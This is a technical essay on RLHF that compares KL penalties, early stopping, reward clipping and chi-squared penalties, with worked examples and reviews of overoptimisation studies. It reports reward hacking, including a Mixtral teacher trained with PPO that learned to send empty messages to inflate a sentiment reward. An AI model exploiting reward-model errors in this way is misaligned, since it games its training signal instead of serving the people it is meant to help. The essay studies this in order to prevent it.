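The direction in which a function rises fastest depends on how you measure the length of a step. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains that measuring length in weights gives the ordinary gradient, while measuring it in KL gives the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by F⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. An optimiser that measures its steps in KL can reach exactly the tilted policy by stopping early.

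The optimiser in question is mirror descent. (The name comes from minimisation, but researchers also use it when maximising rewards.) At each step it chooses the policy that maximises reward minus a charge for moving away from the previous policy:

π_(i+1) = argmax over π of { E[ r(x,y) ] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_i) }.

This is the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/η and with π_i as the reference, so its solution is the previous policy tilted by the reward:

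π_(i+1)(y|x) ∝ π_i(y|x) · exp(η · r(x,y)),

where ∝ means equal after rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Start from π_0 = π_ref. One step gives π_ref·exp(ηr). If k steps give π_ref·exp(kηr), the next step multiplies by another exp(ηr) and gives π_ref·exp((k+1)ηr). Rescaling never disturbs this, because it multiplies every response to a prompt by the same number. By induction,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(kη · r(x,y)) for every k,

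which is the tilted policy with β = 1/(kη). Huang and colleagues give the same proof. The number of steps and the strength of the penalty are then interchangeable: stopping after twice as many steps is the same as halving β. A single run also passes through the optimum for β = 1/η, 1/(2η), 1/(3η) and so on, whereas a developer using a fixed penalty would need a separate run for each value.

With η = 0.5, the three-response policy reaches the β = 1 optimum after two steps and the β = 0.5 optimum after four. At step six, B is near its peak probability, at 54%, and C is at 22%. By step eight, which matches the β = 0.25 optimum, C has risen to 72%. Early stopping gives no more protection here than the penalty does, because both produce policies on the same curve. Huang and colleagues show that exact mirror descent never lowers the probability of the highest-scoring responses from one step to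 the next. This is desirable if the reward is right, but in this example the highest-scoring response, C, is the worst one.

On this path, distance in weights also corresponds to the penalty. Each step adds η·r to the logits, so they move in a straight line at constant speed, and their distance from the start is proportional to 1/β. Huang and colleagues prove the same for any policy with linear logits, provided that the reward is linear in the same features, up to a constant for each prompt. Otherwise, the policy cannot represent the tilted policy.

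The proof also requires a fixed reward and steps solved exactly, and in practice, methods with the same optimum can still give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers runs that periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If every stage converges, the optimum after i stages at a given β is the same as the optimum for the original reference with β/i. Yet lowering β on that schedule while keeping the original reference did not match the results of replacing it. The paper's explanation is that replacing the reference keeps the policy close to the region where the reward model had worked well in the previous stage.

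Language models generate responses one token at a time, which adds another complication. A mirror-descent step can tilt the probability of each next token by its advantage, which is how much that token changes the expected final reward. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that multiplying these tilted token probabilities generally does not give the tilted policy over whole responses. The probabilities at each token have to be rescaled to sum to 1, and the product of the rescaling factors can differ between responses, so it doesn't cancel.

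### The plain gradient takes another path

Most preference tuning follows the gradient with respect to the weights. For the softmax policy, Mei and colleagues give the gradient of the average reward as

rate of change of θ_a = π(a) · ( r(a) − r̄ ),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. A response's logit rises if its reward is above average, as in mirror descent, but the rise is now proportional to the response's probability. In the three-response example r̄ = 0.1002, and the initial rates are

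- A: 0.9 × (0 − 0.1002) = −0.090
- B: 0.0999 × (1 − 0.1002) = +0.090
- C: 0.0001 × (3 − 0.1002) = +0.0003.

C's reward exceeds the average by about three times as much as B's does, but C's logit rises about 310 times more slowly than B's. Mirror descent would raise C's logit three times as fast as B's.

The Fisher matrix F accounts for the whole difference. For this policy, F has π(a)(1 − π(a)) on its diagonal and −π(a)π(b) elsewhere. Multiplying it by the vector of rewards r gives π(a)(r(a) − r̄) for each response a, so the plain gradient is F·r. The natural gradient undoes the multiplication by F and moves the logits by r, up to a constant shift that doesn't affect the probabilities. *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) identifies the natural policy gradient with mirror descent under KL for this reason. A plain gradient run moves quickly in directions where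 F is large, which belong to common responses, and barely moves where F is small.

Following the plain gradient in small steps produces very different policies than mirror descent does. In this table, training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Method and stopping point | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, 4 steps | 0.536 | 0.440 | 0.024 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
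| Plain gradient, time 6.7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mirror descent, 6 steps | 0.242 | 0.540 | 0.218 | 1.19 | 2.27 |
| Plain gradient, time 61 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.00003 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

At nearly equal KL, one policy gives the worst response 22% of the time, while the other almost never does. The tilted policy earns more proxy reward because no other policy with the same KL can earn more. Over half of its reward at this KL comes from C.

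C would still win if the plain-gradient run continued for long enough. While B dominates, the average reward is about 1 and C's reward is higher, so C's logit keeps rising slowly. C overtakes B at a training time of about 370,000, more than 50,000 times as long as B took to overtake A. In mirror descent the corresponding ratio is only 1.6. Early stopping with the plain gradient therefore has a very long window in which to find a good policy. No setting of the KL penalty has that policy as its optimum, because B never exceeds 55% at the optimum.

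This benefit depends on the error being in a rare response. The gradient is small for rare responses whether or not their rewards are correct, so the policy is just as slow to learn good rare responses. Mei and colleagues followed the exact gradient for three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to escape. Stopping in between would have left a policy that favoured the second-best action.

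Adding a KL penalty doesn't necessarily help. Huang and colleagues construct cases of what they call coverage collapse. The reference policy gives the best response a probability of at least one in six, but the plain gradient drives that probability close to zero while the average reward rises. In their illustration, the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/16, a second response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 1/3, and a hundred others have a reward of 0. The second response's logit initially rises nearly four times as fast as the best one's, and the best response loses probability from the first step.

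They prove that if the final policy must be near-optimal in reward, collapse can occur whatever the penalty's strength, because the penalty then has to be weak. The pull back towards the reference is multiplied by π(a), as the reward is, so it is also weak for a response that has become rare. The number of steps needed to recover can grow exponentially with the required accuracy. If a penalised run ends before it recovers, the developer gets a model that is not close to the tilted policy the run was heading towards.

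### What sampling, shared weights and clipping change

These calculations use the exact gradient, which averages over every possible response. A real run estimates it from sampled responses. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives the update from a single sample. With learning rate ε, the logit of the sampled response a changes by ε(1 − π(a)) times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. The logit of every other response b changes by −ε·π(b) times the same advantage. Averaged over samples, this update equals the exact-gradient update, but individual runs can differ a lot from the average.

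At a learning rate of 0.1, the exact gradient raises C's logit by 0.00003 in the first step. With one draw per step, C's logit rises very slightly when the run draws A and falls very slightly when it draws B. Once in 10,000 draws, on average, the run draws C, which raises C's logit by 0.29 and lowers A's by 0.26. That single update raises C's probability by about 70%, which makes a second draw of C more likely. B takes roughly 67 steps to catch up with A, and C has only about a 1% chance of appearing in that time, though the chance grows with each additional step. Early stopping therefore protects most runs because they end before drawing C and receiving its faulty reward, but a few runs draw C by chance and start to move towards it.

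Training on samples from the current policy also tends to keep KL low without any penalty. *RL's Razor* reports that, among policies that solve a new task, this training favours those close to the starting model because it reinforces responses the model already produces. Some of the low KL that a developer might credit to early stopping could therefore come from the sampling.

In the example, each response has its own logit, so C's logit hardly moves until the run draws C. Rarity gives less protection in a language model, where all responses share the same weights. Reinforcing B changes the log-probability of C in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. If C is B with a rare token repeated at the end, that dot product may be large, and C can gain probability without ever being sampled. Training on other prompts can also make C more likely. If repeating that token earns a high score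 on prompts where the model does produce it, the model may start repeating it on this prompt too. The opposite can also happen, when an update made for one response suppresses another that shares its features. The three-logit calculation doesn't show which will occur.

PPO adds clipping. It draws a batch of responses from the current policy, then takes several gradient steps on that batch. At each step, it computes the ratio of each response's current probability to its probability when the batch was drawn. Once the ratio for an above-average response exceeds a limit, typically 1.2, that response stops contributing to the reward gradient. The same happens for a below-average response when its ratio falls below a lower limit, such as 0.8.

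Because the limit is on a ratio, it allows B and C the same proportional growth, and it resets with every batch. A response whose probability grew by 20% in each batch would go from 0.0001 to over 0.5 in 47 batches. Clipping therefore slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit its total distance from the reference policy, which still has to be limited through the number of batches. A response's probability can also exceed the limit within a batch. The first step is never clipped, because every ratio equals 1 at that point. In later steps, a clipped response no longer contributes to raising its own probability, but updates for other responses can still raise it through the shared weights.

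In Huang and colleagues' analysis, clipping mainly reduces the number of samples needed for a reliable update, by limiting the influence of responses whose probability has changed a lot since the batch was drawn. Their guarantees against coverage collapse still rely on a KL penalty towards the most recent policy, and they leave open whether clipping alone could prevent the collapse.

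## What happens on prompts where one response is rewarded very highly?

Tuning depends only on the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, so a high reward has no effect by itself. If a reward model scores every response to a prompt at 50, those scores don't change the policy on that prompt.

Reward models can learn a large gap between the rewards of two responses from little evidence. The training loss on each comparison, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap widens, though ever more slowly, so if one response wins every comparison in the data, no finite gap minimises the loss. DPO has the same problem. A gap of 10 implies that people would choose the better response about 22,000 times for each time they chose the other, and nobody collects enough judgements on a single prompt to support that ratio.

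### The KL penalty has a maximum price

A policy that always gives response y has a KL divergence of log(1/π_ref(y)), so certainty costs

β · log(1/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence of a policy that always gives one response is finite and grows only with the logarithm of that response's rarity under the reference model. If the response has a reference probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about 1.4 units of reward, and any larger reward gap outweighs the penalty for moving the policy from almost never giving the response to always giving it.

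In the three-response example, a policy that always produces C has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.25 the resulting penalty is 2.3, less than C's reward lead of 3 over A, so C dominates the tilted policy. At β = 1 the penalty is 9.2, and C stays rare. The optimal policy never makes C certain, but the probability it leaves to the other responses shrinks exponentially as C's reward lead grows.

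A specific long response usually has a probability far below one in a million under the reference policy. If it gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.5, a policy that always produces that response has a KL divergence of 139 nats from the reference, and the penalty at β = 0.1 is 13.9 units of reward. But a reward model's errors often depend on a feature that many responses share, such as a closing phrase. Restricting the reference policy to responses with that feature gives a KL divergence of only log(1/P), where P is the share of reference responses that have it. If one in a thousand ends with the phrase, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.69 units of reward.

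An obvious remedy is to limit the rewards too. If training caps every reward in the three-response example at 1, B and C tie, so C stays at a thousandth of B's probability at every β. At β = 0.25, the tilted policy gives 14% to A, 86% to B and 0.1% to C. The cap works this well only because it equals B's reward. A cap at 3 would change nothing, and if C really were the best response, a cap at 1 would keep it rare.

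A softer version replaces the reward r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reward of a typical response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the log of the probability that people prefer the response to the typical one. It levels off towards 0 as r rises above r₀, and falls about as fast as r when r is well below r₀. With r₀ = 0, C's lead over B shrinks from 2 to 0.26, and B's lead over A from 1 to 0.38. With the original rewards, B is the most likely response for β between 0.29 and 0.45. With the log-sigmoid rewards, B is the most likely for β between 0.04 and 0.17, and C is still the most likely for smaller β. The largest β in the new range is 4.5 times the smallest, up from 1.6 times, so a developer can choose β less precisely.

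### One β for every prompt

Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, and the reference policy gives the higher-reward response a probability of 1% on both. The reward gap between the responses is 1 on the first prompt and 10 on the second. At β = 1, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by e (about 2.7) on the first prompt and by e^10 (about 22,000) on the second. The probability of that response rises to 2.7% on the first prompt and 99.6% on the second.

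The KL divergence is about 0.01 nats on the low-gap prompt and 4.6 on the high-gap prompt, so their average, 2.3 nats, is far from both. If the training set had 99 low-gap prompts and one high-gap prompt, the average would be 0.055 nats. The policy would appear to have barely moved, even though the high-gap prompt would account for over 80% of that average. The KL on the high-gap prompt also doesn't show how extreme the reward is. This KL cannot exceed log(100), or 4.6 nats, so a gap of 1,000 would give almost the same KL as a gap of 10.

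No single β suits both prompts. At β ≈ 2.2, the favoured response has a probability of 50% on the high-gap prompt but only 1.6% on the low-gap prompt. Lowering β to about 0.22 raises the low-gap figure to 50%, but leaves the other response on the high-gap prompt with a probability of about 10^−18. Such near-certainty is right if people really prefer the favoured response that strongly, but the same β produces it even when the reward gap is an error.

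Developers can also set a target for the reward and let training find the weight. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2 on everyday conversations in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They used two rewards, one for overlap in wording with a model reply and one for matching its intent. In place of gold reward, they used an average of other automatic text measures. This average rose and then fell as either reward increased, and the pair of values that maximized it differed from the peaks found for each reward separately. They point out that early stopping is awkward with two rewards because each stops being a useful proxy at a different value.

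Two of Moskovitz and colleagues' methods keep the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to reach its turning point. Training adjusts a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each reward. The weight rises while the reward is below its turning point and falls once the reward is above it. They report better evaluation scores with constraints, though the evaluation was automatic and covered one small model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model.

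These targets apply to the average over prompts, so they can stop the average from climbing too far, but one extreme prompt can meet them almost alone. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) formulates constrained RLHF with the same kind of average and notes that the optimal policy has a closed form once the multipliers are fixed. When training minimises KL and there is one reward with multiplier μ, that form is the tilted policy with β = 1/μ. The constraint therefore selects a β, which the two prompts share as before. If the unfavoured responses have a reward of 0, a target of 5 for the average reward gives almost exactly the β = 1 policy, and the high-gap prompt supplies more than 99% of the reward.

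### One clock for every prompt

Early stopping ends training on all prompts at the same moment, although they move at different speeds. Let p be the favoured response's probability on one of the two prompts and u its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If each response has its own logit, the plain gradient raises the favoured logit at the rate p(1 − p)·gap and lowers the other at the same rate. In the limit of small steps, then,

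du/dt = 2p(1 − p) · gap = gap / (1 + cosh u),

which integrates to

u + sinh u = constant + gap · t.

At the start p is 1%, so u is −4.6 and the left-hand side is −54.1. The favoured response reaches 50% when u = 0, which happens when gap·t = 54.1. That takes a training time of 54 on the low-gap prompt and 5.4 on the high-gap prompt. By time 54, the favoured response on the high-gap prompt is at 99.9%. If the run stops at 5.4 instead, the favoured response on the low-gap prompt has risen only from 1% to 1.1%.

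To compare this with the KL penalty, we can stop training when the low-gap prompt reaches 2.7%, the value it reaches with the penalty at β = 1. The table also includes a prompt with a gap of 100.

| Reward gap | Favoured response at the start | Optimum with a KL penalty, β = 1 | Plain gradient stopped at t = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 1% | all but 4 × 10^−42 | 99.98% |

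At a reward gap of 10, the two methods fail equally for anyone using the model, but the failure grows differently as the gap widens. The penalty lets the log-odds of the favoured response rise in proportion to the gap. Under the plain gradient, they eventually rise only with the logarithm of the gap, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the favoured response nears certainty. At a gap of 100, the early-stopped policy still gives the other response about once in 6,300 attempts, so later training on a corrected reward could sample it and recover. A penalised run that follows the same gradient also slows near certainty, so it would take impractically long to reach its own optimum.

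The penalty does help with the low-gap prompt, because training can continue on it after the high-gap prompt has settled at 99.6%. With early stopping alone, any extra steps for low-gap prompts also train the high-gap prompts further.

### Reward spread and the size of the gradient

In a real language model, the speed at which a prompt moves depends on how much the rewards vary among the responses the policy is likely to give. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the length of a prompt's average gradient is at most a constant times

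(standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where the constant depends on the response length and on how strongly the weights affect the logits. If all the likely responses score about the same, the prompt contributes almost nothing to training, even when that score is poor. They extend the result to PPO.

The bound only limits how large the gradient can be, so the gradient can be small even when the standard deviation of the rewards is large. For two responses with probabilities p and 1 − p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) times the reward gap, while the gradient's length is √2·p(1 − p) times the gap. If one response has a probability of one in a million and the gap is 1,000, the standard deviation is 1 but the gradient's length is only 0.0014. As with C, an extreme reward on a very rare response has little effect on the average gradient.

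Razin and colleagues tested the effect on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 lowered the average training reward from 0.10 to between 0.01 and 0.05, whereas supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised it to 0.54. The Adam optimiser does not solve the problem, because it rescales the combined update without changing each prompt's share of it. Training was also slow in a separate experiment with exact gradients on small classification tasks, so a failure to sample good responses was not the only cause.

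Those experiments did not use rewards learned from human feedback, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested learned reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They also proved a related bound for the KL-penalised objective: the time needed for a given gain in reward is at least of the order of the average reward variance to the power −1/3. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models, all rescaled to a common range. Across the reward models, initial reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the increase in gold reward.

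During the first couple of passes, one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. With longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A stopping time that suits one reward model may therefore be much too late for another that spreads its scores more widely. The correlations compare whole reward models, so they do not measure how unevenly the policy moves across prompts within a run.

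GRPO makes prompts move at more similar speeds, because it subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and, in its usual form, divides by the group's standard deviation. If a single response in a group of eight scores above the rest, which all tie, its normalised score is √7, or about 2.6, whether its lead is 0.1 or 1,000. With exact averages, the gap cancels out of the equation for the two prompts, which becomes

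du/dt = 2√(p(1 − p)).

The favoured response now reaches 50% at the same time on both prompts, so early stopping no longer involves a trade-off between them. However, a reward gap of 0.01, which may be noise in the reward model, affects training as much as a gap of 10.

Normalisation also changes the effect of the KL penalty. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, with the correct gradient, and β = 1, the favoured response's probability settles at about 15% on both prompts, compared with 2.7% and 99.6% without normalisation. Below β ≈ 0.4 it does not settle, because the standard deviation shrinks as the favoured response approaches certainty, and dividing by it makes the normalised gap grow faster than the penalty. In practice, the reward stops raising the probability once every response in the sampled group scores the same.

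### Heavy-tailed errors

A policy can sometimes gain a lot of reward with much less KL divergence than it would need to give the highly rewarded response with certainty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case where the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy meets both.

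When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by moving a small probability onto responses with extreme rewards. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t^−3 for large t. Giving responses with rewards above 1,000 one time in 100 raises the average reward by at least 10 and adds about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Giving responses with rewards above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10, but adds only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, e^−t, either change would add about 10 nats. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses to prompt x, is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the tilted policy does not exist.

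Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, but its average quality must be almost the same as the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the finished text and to have a finite average, but it doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. It shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that in actual training, reward and KL would more likely both grow, perhaps with some improvement in quality.

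When the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a smaller β raises quality as well as error, because the tilt exp((quality + error)/β) splits into one factor for each. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, for example, its average rises by 1/β. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

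To find out which case applies, "Catastrophic Goodhart" examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the best sequence found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats but only about 0.026 more reward. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be about 50 times the gain in reward.

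This makes gibberish less of a concern, but the search maximised reward without requiring plausible text, and a fluent response with a slightly lower score could require far less KL. Light tails also don't rule out overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues observed in their reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are dependent in practice, as they are for C, which has a large error and the worst quality of the three. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but large errors occur only among mediocre responses, so selecting for ever higher proxy reward doesn't improve quality.

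Capping each response's reward prevents this failure by removing the heavy tail. Capping the average reward does not prevent it, because a policy can still reach the cap through a few extreme responses while barely increasing the KL divergence. However, clipping can introduce error when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose clipped reward would not account for very large gains and losses.

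Changing the penalty instead leaves the rewards intact. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x) − 1,

grows with the ratio of the probabilities, where KL grows with its logarithm. Making a one-in-a-million response certain costs nearly a million units of chi-squared divergence, compared with 13.8 nats of KL. In the heavy-tailed example, giving responses with rewards above 1,000 one time in 100 costs about 100,000 units. More generally, the gain in average reward is at most √(χ² × variance), where the variance is that of the reward under the reference policy. If that variance is finite, a small divergence allows only a small gain.

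The favoured response's probability now rises in proportion to the gap. If the penalty is weighted so that this probability is again 2.7% on the low-gap prompt, it reaches 18% on the high-gap prompt, compared with 99.6% under KL. A large enough gap can still overcome the penalty, and a gap of 59 would make the favoured response certain. The penalty also limits rare responses just as much when their high rewards are correct, and it is hard to estimate from samples because a few responses with very large ratios dominate the average.

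*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) develops a chi-squared method for preference tuning and argues that a KL penalty does not make a policy cautious enough where the data leave the reward uncertain. It analyzes training on a fixed set of comparisons, so its guarantees may not hold for reinforcement learning with a faulty reward model. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also discusses chi-squared penalties. In its experiments in four realistic environments and a small grid world, limiting changes in how often an agent visits each situation could prevent reward hacking while the true reward rose.

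### What a fixed KL budget can buy

A hard limit on KL seems to solve the problem of a reward large enough to outweigh any penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, adopted such a limit after having trouble with the usual fixed penalty per token. They used PPO to train Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play a teacher in conversation with a student, also played by Mixtral. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply between 0 and 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. With the fixed penalty, the teacher eventually found a strategy with a reward so high that the penalty no longer mattered. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the teacher never learned much. They mention this difficulty but give no measurements of it.

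They then gave the policy a KL budget for each 256-token conversation. At every token, one output of the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use. The program mixes the trained distribution with Mixtral's original one so that the divergence matches that amount, then subtracts the chosen token's log-ratio from the budget. Cohen and colleagues raised the budget gradually during training, to 10 nats in four runs and 20 in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others.

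With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student usually sent an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which increased the reward by fitting more replies into the conversation. It used most of its KL budget on the first few messages. After that, sending empty messages added almost no KL divergence, because Mixtral already assigns high probability to more empty messages once a conversation contains several. With 10 nats, the teacher only partly learned this behaviour.

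GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total KL budget, which halved the average KL per token. Empty messages became more frequent with the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average KL per token is low, just as it can when the average over prompts is low. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total KL.

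The result also shows a weakness in bounded rewards. Each reply could earn at most 1, but the number of replies was unlimited, so the teacher could raise its total reward by making the replies shorter and more numerous.

A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always show any behaviour that the reference policy shows at least once in 22,000 conversations, since log(22,000) is about 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. They argue that a model trained to imitate people must give some probability to behaviour it has never seen, because it cannot rule that behaviour out, and that reinforcement learning then exploits this probability. They prove that, with an idealised reference policy that combines every computable explanation of its data, giving more weight to short ones, a nearly reward-maximising policy can have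 a small KL after any simple, unprecedented event. The bound depends on how briefly a program can describe the reward, the event and the target value, not on how long the policy then runs. The teacher experiment supports the claim about simple behaviour, but it does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

Applying the KL budget to each prompt separately would at least stop a large KL on one prompt from reducing the budget left for another. On the two prompts above, a limit of 1 nat each would cap the favoured response's probability at 36%, however large the reward gap. Without a β as well, the probability would also rise to 36% on the low-gap prompt, because KL within the limit would not be penalised. Keeping β = 1 and adding the limit gives 2.7% on the low-gap prompt and 36% on the high-gap prompt.

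Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead. Their version would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. If one of those models is correct, a behaviour the person would never show has a probability of zero, and no reward can offset the KL penalty for it. These lowest probabilities generally sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the system asks a person for help. The researchers could not test the proposal, because nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model.

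## Do penalised and early-stopped runs differ in experiments?

A KL penalty slows a policy's movement away from the reference policy, so after the same number of steps a penalised run has usually moved less than an unpenalised one. If the penalised run gives better answers at that point, the penalty may have led to a better policy, or it may only have kept training from going too far, as stopping the other run sooner would have. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to compare the runs at the same KL from the reference policy. Researchers often compare reinforcement-learning algorithms this way, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). Gao and colleagues made this comparison for the KL penalty in 2022, and later papers on the penalty regularly cite their result.

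### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-series models throughout their synthetic setup. The 6-billion-parameter gold model, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Only one set of runs used a KL penalty.

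As each policy moved away from its starting point, its gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), and let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The curve that fitted the results was

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs. One value of α worked for every size of proxy reward model, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. A policy trained against a larger proxy could therefore move further before its gold reward peaked, and the peak was higher.

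The curve's slope is α − β − β·log d, so the gain peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1). At s times that distance, the gain is s(1 − log s) times its peak value, whatever α and β are.

| KL, relative to the KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% |
| one half | 95% |
| equal | 100% |
| twice | 92% |
| four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping too late loses more gold reward than stopping too early by the same factor. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If gold reward peaks at step 1,000, the curve of gold reward against KL therefore implies that the policy has 85% of the maximum gain at step 500 and 61% at step 2,000. By about step 2,700, the policy is no better than it was before tuning.

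Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several, rather than deriving it, and it can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. Their formula for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd), had a stronger test. They chose it using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extrapolation. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, but the policy can keep lengthening its answers past the point where that helps. Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model would not explain the fall, since the gold reward would still rise with the proxy.

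The larger of the two policies, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less from tuning. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, so in this experiment the larger policy did not need a smaller KL budget.

The formula also predicts how much developers gain by collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. Each stage gains (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), so the k stages together gain β·d·log k more than a single run over the same distance. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

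### The same gold reward, but a higher proxy reward

In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With stronger penalties, KL levelled off during training. The curves of gold reward against KL overlapped for the different penalties, so stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment could give the same KL and gold reward as a penalised run. Gao and colleagues call the penalty's effect on gold reward "akin to early stopping".

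At the same KL, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. The difference in proxy reward shows that the runs had learned different policies. A developer who could see only the reward model's scores would have judged the penalised policy to be better.

The higher proxy reward is expected, because a penalised run takes more steps to reach a given KL and so has more time to approach the tilted policy, which has the highest proxy reward possible at that KL. The mathematics does not imply that the gold rewards should match. In the three-response example, the tilted policy's extra proxy reward came from response C.

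This result is limited to one policy size and one proxy size, and Gao and colleagues judged the overlap by looking at the curves. They mostly kept PPO's default settings and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to such choices. In an online discussion after publication, one of the researchers said that other settings had not always produced the effect, although it had also appeared in other environments, and that they were less confident in it than in the paper's other results.

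In the unpenalised runs, PPO's limit on each update still slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues say they don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. Their result therefore concerns adding a KL penalty to PPO, and an algorithm without this limit might benefit more from one.

### What the difference in proxy reward might mean

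A reader in the same online discussion argued that the equivalence must fail when the reward model is good enough. If the proxy matched the gold model perfectly, proxy reward and gold reward would be equal. A penalised run that reached a higher proxy reward than an early-stopped run at the same KL would then also reach a higher gold reward.

The researcher who replied had no firm explanation but guessed that the difference comes from training length. Penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and the extra steps may let the policy exploit errors in the reward model. With a good enough reward model, there would be few errors to exploit, and the advantage in proxy reward might disappear.

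Under one of these accounts, penalised runs should pull ahead in gold reward as reward models improve, while under the other, their lead in proxy reward should shrink. Repeating the penalty sweep with reward models of several sizes would distinguish between the accounts, but the 2022 sweep used only one size.

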